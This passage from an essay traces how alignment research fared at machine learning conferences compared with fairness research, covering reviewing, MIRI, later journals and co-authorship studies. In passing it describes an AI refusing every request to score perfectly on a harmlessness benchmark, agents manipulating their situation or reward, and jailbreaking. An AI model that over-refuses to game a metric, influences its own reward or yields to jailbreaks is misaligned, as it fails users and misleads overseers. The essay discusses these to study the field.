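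NeurIPS also recruited area chairs in a way that favoured established topics. Shah and colleagues report that the organisers needed about 100 area chairs in 2016 and considered the previous year's subject areas when choosing them. If alignment papers were accepted at that year's overall rate of about 23 percent, the two accepted came from about nine submissions. One chair usually handled 20 or more, so the organisers had no reason to recruit one for alignment. A chair from reinforcement learning would naturally pick reviewers from the same field.

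In 2016 the organisers asked for at least one author per paper to review, so a small field had about as many volunteer reviewers per paper as a large one. The shortage was mainly of invited reviewers and chairs.

Better-qualified reviewers don't always help a paper, because they notice more mistakes. Alignment papers lacked a reviewer who could tell the others why the problem mattered, since the published reviews seldom called it important. Several reviewers of the equal opportunity paper could explain why fairness mattered.

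### MIRI, LessWrong and effective altruism

Between 2016 and 2018, much of the discussion of alignment took place outside universities. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it wrote for the public and helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit, then moved to technical research in 2013. Many alignment researchers posted their ideas and commented on each other's on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Many members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, consider advanced AI a leading danger. Open Philanthropy described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and "not a part of mainstream academia".

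These groups shared ideas mostly online. MIRI's April 2018 newsletter announced one new paper and two shorter write-ups. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed several new posts, including "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well". The abbreviations stand for theories of how to make decisions, and a reinforcement learning researcher might not have recognised them. A forum post gets comments within hours and needs no experiments, but it doesn't count as a publication when its author applies for an academic job.

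Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained this choice in *2018 Update*, published in November 2018. MIRI wanted to become less confused about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful optimiser at a goal. Soares (2018) wrote that no AI venue would take a paper whose main message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He added that he was spending little time on papers, and apologised that those he had written for academic publication explained poorly what he had learned.

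In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default. MIRI wanted its researchers to think freely, without having to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders or worry that an idea might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares admitted that this would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who thought the experiment useful because others could learn from its consequences. But the policy can't explain why MIRI was missing from NeurIPS in these years, because submissions for the 2018 conference had closed six months before Soares announced it.

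MIRI was too small to have contributed many papers anyway. In 2016 Soares hoped to raise its annual budget from about $2 million to between $3 million and $4 million, which would pay for nine core researchers. If each had submitted one paper a year to NeurIPS and reviewers had accepted 23 percent of them, MIRI would have added about two papers a year. That would have doubled the number of alignment papers at the 2016 conference but hardly affected the comparison with fairness.

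### Evidence of stigma

The best evidence that association with MIRI put people off comes from Open Philanthropy's account of its 2016 grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff believed MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". They wrote that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or unwilling to do technical work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". They also thought some unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff had created similar risks.

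This evidence is better than most because Open Philanthropy published it at the time and had little reason to invent it. Open Philanthropy shared MIRI's concern about advanced AI and was giving MIRI $500,000. MIRI's staff also read the page before it was published. But the page names no researchers and gives no examples, so we can't tell how many people Open Philanthropy had heard this from.

Open Philanthropy describes two reactions among researchers, avoiding the subject and dismissing the problem. Researchers who avoided the subject would have written fewer alignment papers, which supports the supply explanation. Those who dismissed the problem could have given alignment papers worse reviews, but Open Philanthropy doesn't say that any did.

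Academics could also think poorly of MIRI's research without being prejudiced against its community. The reviewers in 2016 generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy concluded that an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. Its technical advisors mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial for making AI safe. But the outside academic who reviewed the paper on computer-checked proofs found it impressive. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy noted that Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better, or been more sympathetic because he had also worked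 with MIRI.

Soares wrote in 2018 that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI's researchers get excited about something like logical induction. That sounds more like puzzlement than hostility, and he partly blamed the papers, because readers who tried to infer MIRI's aims from them often guessed wrong. Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI had improved by then, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended a further $3.75 million over three years.

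Later recollections are much weaker evidence. Researchers who complained about peer review several years afterwards mostly said that reviewers didn't know the subject, not that they despised the people who worked on it. The thread mocking Ngo's paper shows contempt for the community, but not among reviewers.

There is also some evidence against a strong stigma. In 2016 several researchers with ties to the community had papers at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected academic conference. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom led at Oxford and which was one of the community's few university bases, describes the papers in its *FHI Annual Review 2016*. Its associate Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers presented a solution to an old problem in game theory. Leike also won the best student paper award for a different paper, but this is weaker evidence about attitudes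 to alignment because that paper was on reinforcement learning, a standard topic. Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which is about machines that people can switch off. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, pinned posts about it to the top of their Twitter pages, so they were evidently willing to be publicly associated with it.

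### Two accepted papers with ties to the community

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2018, is a difficult case for the view that association with the community kept papers out. Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with MIRI. Mindermann had done the work at the Future of Humanity Institute but was by then at the Vector Institute in Toronto.

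The reviewers didn't see these affiliations, but they had plenty of clues. In the introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "value alignment problem", cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and warn that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI systems take on tasks such as planning cities or helping to run companies. They had also posted a version online in December 2017, so a reviewer could have looked up their names.

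The rest of the paper looks like ordinary reinforcement learning. It represents a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behaviour, so somebody who keeps drinking tea may want tea and plan well, or may want to avoid it and plan very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this ambiguity to David Hume's point that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. They also state it as a theorem and compare it with known results in machine learning, so a reviewer who had never heard of MIRI could check the argument.

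One acceptance is only modest evidence against stigma. Suppose that NeurIPS accepts 20 percent of papers like this one if reviewers are impartial and 10 percent if they are biased against the community, and that somebody considers the two possibilities equally likely. After seeing one such paper accepted, they should put the probability of bias at

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.2}=\frac{1}{3}$$

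Even this overstates what we can learn. The paper is well known partly because NeurIPS accepted it, and reviewers may have rejected similar papers.

The paper on interrupting groups of agents came from outside the community. El Mhamdi and his colleagues worked in a distributed computing group at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In the abstract published by NIPS, they name Orseau and Armstrong's work on a single agent as their starting point and explain why it doesn't extend easily to several agents. So the reviewers knew from the first paragraph where the problem came from, and this doesn't appear to have hurt the paper.

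The Lausanne paper is also a counterexample to the reluctance that Open Philanthropy described, since academics who had no need to work on one of the community's problems did so a year later. Orseau's position at DeepMind may have helped, because citing his paper with Armstrong could look like citing a famous laboratory. Russell's group at Berkeley had money from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, both close to the community, and still published at NeurIPS. If there was a stigma, it probably attached more to MIRI and its way of writing than to the subject or everyone who shared MIRI's concerns.

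### Fairness and alignment as intellectual movements

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare new fields to political movements. In their theory, a group of researchers organises to change what a field believes or studies, and the change is contentious because attention, jobs and money are limited. Frickel and Gross propose four conditions that help such a movement appear or succeed.

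| Condition | Fairness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| High-status researchers are unhappy with the field's main tendencies | Kleinberg and Kearns worked on the problem | Russell openly criticised the field's aims |
| The movement has money, jobs and prestige | Universities, companies and foundations | A few funders, two laboratories and Berkeley |
| Members regularly meet possible recruits | A yearly workshop from 2014 and FAT* from 2018 | A centre at Berkeley from 2016, some workshops and LessWrong |
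| Members present their ideas in a way that suits the field | As a constraint on a classifier | As reinforcement learning at Berkeley and the laboratories, but seldom at MIRI |

Alignment meets the first condition at least as well as fairness does. Russell had co-written one of the standard textbooks on AI and argued that the field was wrong to assume a machine's goal would be given correctly. Kleinberg and Kearns brought their reputations to fairness but objected less to machine learning. The two fields also differed in resources, though the difference is hard to measure. Fairness had its clearest advantage in places to recruit. Its yearly workshop, which met at NeurIPS in 2014 and alongside ICML in 2018, attracted people who already published at such conferences. LessWrong also attracted many readers, but fewer of them knew how to write a conference paper.

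MIRI's leaders knew about this theory before 2016. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel for its website (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. He thought a new idea also needs champions who build networks and alliances, and he suggested that academics who wanted to change their field's direction might use the theory.

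Soares took nearly the opposite view in 2018. He thought that machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after its main advocates had clarified their own ideas, and that clear concepts would spread quickly once somebody found them. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electricity and magnetism but couldn't express it in equations. Most physicists could safely ignore the notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few lines of mathematics. Soares therefore encouraged MIRI's researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience, which is almost the reverse of the fourth condition.

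Frickel's account fits the conference record better. Alignment ideas reached the main track when people such as Russell and Christiano rewrote them for machine learning researchers. Soares could answer that these people had played Maxwell's part. He also wasn't trying to influence the field, so he would not have considered a lack of NeurIPS papers a failure.

The theory is easier to fit to these two fields in hindsight than to test on them. Muehlhauser called the four conditions a starting point rather than the result of a comprehensive analysis, and Frickel said that case studies alone reveal little about the broader forces behind such movements. The conditions also concern the success of whole movements. A movement with many recruits and well-presented ideas will both submit more papers and get better reviews, so we can't use the theory to work out how much of fairness's lead came from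 more submissions and how much from better reviews.

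## What safety researchers learned

After 2018, researchers who worried about advanced AI tried several ways to win more acceptance for their work. Most of them now called their field AI safety, which covers both alignment and work on making present systems reliable. Few of them drew an explicit lesson from the success of fairness research. Andrew Critch did, when he argued that fairness papers had helped make public demands on AI companies look reasonable. Dan Hendrycks and the founders of a new alignment journal gave reasons that concerned academic readers and reviewers in general.

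### Safety problems with a score

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt presented safety as a set of open problems in machine learning. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years earlier. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary that lists four problems:

- Robustness: keeping systems reliable when somebody attacks them or something very unusual happens.
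- Monitoring: noticing anomalies, malicious use and abilities that nobody meant a model to have.
- Alignment: building models that represent human values which are hard to specify, and that pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI, for example by improving computer security.

Researchers can turn much of this into tasks with a score. To study anomalies, they might train a model on one kind of picture, mix in pictures of another kind, and have a detector rate how strange each picture is. A common measure is how often a random strange picture is rated higher than a random ordinary one. If two ordinary pictures are rated 0.1 and 0.4 and two strange ones 0.3 and 0.9, the strange picture is rated higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the detector scores 75 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. Reviewers can use these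 scores to compare the detector with last year's.

In *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of online posts, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained that the paper was written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then went through many of the same problems again, presenting work on them as a way to reduce that risk. This is firmer evidence of deliberate framing than the contrast between the human-preferences paper and OpenAI's post about it, because an author gives the reason. But it shows what Hendrycks expected of academics, who might have been more tolerant than he thought.

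A good score may also mean little for the systems that worried safety researchers most. Jan Leike, who had co-written "AI Safety Gridworlds", helped lead a session on this doubt at an effective altruism conference. According to *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, the session examined the assumptions of the whole approach, starting from a blog post about a "paradigmatic gap". Critics of alignment research had similarly doubted its relevance to future systems.

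Researchers may also start to care more about the score than about safety. Hendrycks himself later co-wrote *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites it as a criticism of using benchmarks as stand-ins for judgements about values.

### Fairness and alignment as one subject

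Another group of researchers put fairness and alignment under the same heading. In May 2019, researchers from DeepMind and several European universities held a workshop at ICLR in New Orleans and divided safety into three areas: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances), and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does). The workshop's abstract, *Safe Machine Learning*, lists fairness under specification, next to reward hacking and side effects.

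A hiring program that learns from past decisions resembles a boat that collects points, because both optimize a stand-in for what people want. One of the 2016 reviewers of the equal opportunity paper had made much the same point without mentioning alignment, objecting that biased human decisions are a poor record of who deserved the job.

Silvia Chiappa and Jan Leike taught a similar tutorial, *Safe Machine Learning*, at ICML a few weeks later. Its abstract defines specification problems as those where a system's objective is only a surrogate for the desired one, and lists fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents as a particular focus. In their slides, Chiappa and Leike (2019) charted safety problems by how soon they would matter and whether they came from faults or misuse. They classed fairness as a short-term fault, and alignment and shutdown problems as long-term faults.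 SafeML also lists Chiappa as one of the workshop's organisers, so the workshop and the tutorial aren't evidence that two conferences reached the same idea independently.

Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, explained that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were on adversarial examples, 5 on alignment and only 2 on fairness. Krakovna attributed the imbalance to the submissions, since half of those on near-term problems were about adversarial examples. Fairness researchers also had their own conference by then, so they had less need to submit to the workshop.

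The alignment papers were more varied than the ones NeurIPS had accepted. Krueger and colleagues showed that an agent may change its situation to make its task easier. For example, a household robot predicting whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, when the answer is easier to guess. Clark and Hadfield presented no new algorithm and proposed that governments oversee a private market in AI regulation.

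In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) made a more philosophical case for joining fairness research and technical safety research. They saw continuities between the two and asked for more attention to "social value alignment", which means aligning AI with the many different values that groups of people hold. An alignment researcher who wants a machine to do what people want has to decide which people, and fairness researchers had more experience with that question.

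Critch drew the most explicit lesson from fairness. He came to it from long-term safety, having co-founded an organisation because he expected deep learning to make alignment urgent. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) starts from "governance demands", his term for social and political pressure for AI to be, for example, fair or unlikely to cause human extinction. A company can resist such a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it. That claim is plausible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but much less so if researchers have already published them. Critch thought fairness researchers had supplied methods for meeting an existing demand, and so had strengthened the case for governing AI at all. He wanted safety researchers to do the same for demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years.

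He then gave each of ten research areas two scores out of 10, one for how much it helped to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and one for how neglected it was. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of the areas are below.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 |
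| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Critch rated fairness far above preference learning, the subject of Christiano and colleagues' paper and of much of the alignment work that NeurIPS had accepted. He reasoned that companies would pay for preference learning anyway because it helps them sell products. He also argued that preference learning research usually involved one person and one machine, while fairness research at least dealt with a machine that affects many people. He admitted that most fairness researchers were not thinking about extinction.

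Critch was more interested in what fairness papers achieved after publication than in how they got past reviewers, so his essay isn't advice on publishing. His argument also works better for some demands than for others. A government doesn't have to wait for a new algorithm before requiring an AI company to keep detailed records and show them to inspectors, as makers of medical equipment already do.

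Grouping the subjects together has drawbacks for both sides. Panellists at the ICLR workshop warned that near-term and long-term problems often look alike, but that a solution to one may not help with the other. For example, a lender can move a threshold without borrowers trying to take control of it, whereas an advanced agent might try to influence its own reward. Some ethics researchers have a more political complaint, that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument, and people who believe it have little reason to welcome alignment researchers into a shared field.

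### A forum and a journal

The Alignment Forum, a website for posts about alignment research, opened in 2018, the same year as the first FAT* conference. Unlike FAT* papers, its posts weren't formal publications.

In 2026 a group led by Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a peer-reviewed journal, the Alignment Journal. They gave the faults of existing venues as their reasons and didn't mention fairness. They thought machine learning conferences had published some strong alignment work but valued short-term capabilities over long-term understanding and relied on reviewers who were "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They found traditional journals slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research. They also thought that workshops did little for a researcher's career and that only the most popular work on the Alignment Forum got a deep reading from experts.

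The journal's plans address the shortage of qualified reviewers that Open Philanthropy had met in 2016. The editors intend to announce submissions publicly so that anyone can volunteer to review them, and to pay reviewers. Under one possible scale, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, and $100 for each week saved before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn

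$$100+20\times20+100=600$$

dollars. A reviewer also writes a public abstract of each accepted paper, with its weaknesses, so that outsiders can tell why the journal accepted it.

The organisers tried such abstracts at a small conference in 2025. Daniel Herrmann wrote one about Abram Demski's paper on when an agent would trust its own way of making decisions. He warns that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and says the paper's value lies in clarifying concepts. Herrmann treated this as something readers should know, though a reviewer in 2016 had counted a similar feature against *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

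The Alignment Journal almost reverses the preferences of the machine learning conferences. Its editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They accept theorems, conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and attempts at formalisation that failed for an explainable reason. *Corrigibility*, with its list of requirements and failed proposals, would fit this description well. The editors reject papers that only introduce a benchmark or dataset, and essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

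Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a senior editor and Paul Christiano is an adviser. Both had papers in the NeurIPS main track in 2017, so demand for a separate venue doesn't come only from people whose papers the conferences rejected.

A journal run by specialists may convince only other specialists. The founders worry that paying reviewers could look "weird or untrustworthy to the wider academic community", and they hope to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Authors who publish there can't publish the same work at NeurIPS or ICML, so the journal could make alignment research rarer at the conferences where its authors most need to be known. It also moves away from the idea of a shared subject, because the editors say they're currently unlikely to review papers on ethics or the effects of AI on society. Nobody yet knows how other academics will treat the journal, which began with invited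 manuscripts and planned to open submissions to everybody in October 2026.

### Waiting before measuring

Some researchers preferred to leave alignment informal for longer. Soares defended this in 2018, when he prioritised becoming less confused over writing papers. The history of fairness offers a better-documented argument for the same caution, although it comes from critics of fairness research who weren't giving advice on alignment. Only two years after the equal opportunity paper, Green and Hu complained that people confused satisfying a metric with being fair.

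Alignment researchers could fall into the same habit. A company might measure how harmless its chatbot is by giving it 100 dangerous requests and counting refusals. A chatbot that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score. This test lets the company put off the difficult question of how many unnecessary refusals to accept to prevent one dangerous answer. The company would have to answer that question if it added a test of helpfulness.

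Critch was also worried, because he expected "socially-simplistic" versions of alignment, with one person and one machine, to take off while researchers still thought it too early to study societies full of such machines. He compared this to deep learning, which had taken off while many researchers thought it too soon to work on alignment.

People on the other side can reply that unformalised work is hard to check. Roytburg and Miller describe a version of this reply, the Scoping Argument, in which engineers object that a call for justice in AI ethics may be right but doesn't tell them what to change in a model. A reviewer has a similar problem with a purely verbal argument, because two competent readers can disagree about whether it works and have no proof or experiment to settle it.

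NeurIPS now has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track gives conceptual work a recognised place at the conference, though not the same standing as a theorem. Its recent experience illustrates the burden of checking arguments. For 2026 the organisers required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, because they thought that AI-written text leaves the work of verification to reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) reports that they ran 969 submissions through software that detects AI writing, rejected 178 (18.4 percent) without review, and asked for evidence of how another 123 (12.7 percent) had been written.

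An AI-writing detector flagged at least half the text in 70.5 percent of the position papers, compared with 43.7 percent of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track. The organisers attributed the difference partly to something specific to position papers, but didn't say what. One likely reason is that a chatbot can write a plausible argument in minutes, while somebody still has to run an experiment. If so, editors who want more conceptual work will have to put more effort into finding the good papers, which gives some support to the Alignment Journal's decision to pay for reviews.

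### Safety and ethics authors since 2020

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the two research communities had remained. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and FAccT, as FAT* is now called. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not out yet. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to select those whose titles and abstracts were mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. Two human judges checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90 percent of them.

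They classified each paper by its share of safety and ethics terms, and each author by their papers taken together.

| | Safety terms only | Ethics terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

The study included about as many safety papers as ethics papers. Since FAccT and a conference on AI and ethics together supplied 1,349 of the total, safety papers may well have outnumbered ethics papers elsewhere. But the safety count includes work on interpretability, robustness and safety testing, so it isn't comparable with the handful of alignment papers at NeurIPS in 2016 and 2017. Safety and ethics together made up 6.7 percent of the study's NeurIPS papers and 5.1 percent of its ICML papers.

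The study's best-known result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors on the same side. Roytburg and Miller describe the authors as working exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right, because a joint paper counts towards both authors' records. An author with only safety papers could never have written one with an author who had only ethics papers, so the figure would be 100 percent.

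Their other percentages suggest what happened. They report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within the group. For every collaboration between the groups, there were then

$$\frac{0.735}{0.265}+\frac{0.682}{0.318}\approx4.92$$

within them, and $4.92/5.92$ is 83.1 percent. The calculation therefore had only two groups, and it must have put at least some of the authors who used both kinds of term into one or the other. Such authors are 51 percent of those with at least two papers, which is hard to square with the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

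The separation is still greater than chance would produce. The real network was significantly more divided than the many versions in which the study shuffled the authors' labels. The study also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
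| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, after shuffling | 21.5% |

A safety author and an ethics author were less likely to be connected than chance would predict, but slightly more likely than two ethics authors. Ethics researchers seem to work in many small groups, so some of their distance from safety researchers comes from being far from everyone, including each other. Within seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-field pairs was no longer significant.

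Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among authors, the figure is still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who link everybody in the network, and little of it comes from the divide between the fields.

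Co-authorship is only indirect evidence of how people review, since two researchers who would never write a paper together may still judge each other's work fairly. But area chairs pick reviewers partly from people they know, so a divided co-authorship network makes them less likely to send an alignment paper to someone from the ethics side.

### Better presentation or language models?

Alignment papers are much more common at the main conferences than they were in 2018. Since then, safety researchers have improved their presentation, and companies have released language models that millions of people use. Either change could explain the increase, and Roytburg and Miller's yearly totals for safety and ethics papers help only a little in separating the two explanations.

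| Year | Safety and ethics papers | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | |
| 2021 | 667 | +31% |
| 2022 | 938 | +41% |
| 2023 | 1,181 | +26% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | +58% |

The number of papers grew by 84 percent in the two years to 2022 and doubled in the two years after. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so growth was already fast before most people had used a chatbot. The big jump came in 2024, which fits the idea that ChatGPT drew researchers to the subject and that they took a year or so to publish. But the totals include ethics papers, and the conferences were also growing. The totals leave out rejected papers, so we can't tell from them whether acceptance rates changed.

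Language models changed what researchers could show reviewers. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into giving answers that its makers trained it to refuse. A reviewer who doubts that this happens can try it on a product they already use. In 2017, alignment researchers had to ask reviewers to care about whether a simulated agent avoided lava on a grid. Better presentation could not have given them an example like jailbreaking, because the systems that fail in this way didn't exist yet.

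Work that relied on argument seems to have gained less. Ngo and colleagues' mixed success at ICML and ICLR is weak evidence either way, because it concerns one paper. The Alignment Journal's rules are better evidence. In 2026 its founders, several of them well connected in machine learning, still thought that theoretical and conceptual alignment work lacked a good venue, but saw no need to provide one for benchmark papers. If they're right, language models helped alignment researchers mainly by letting them run better experiments, and reviewers still preferred experiments about as much as before.
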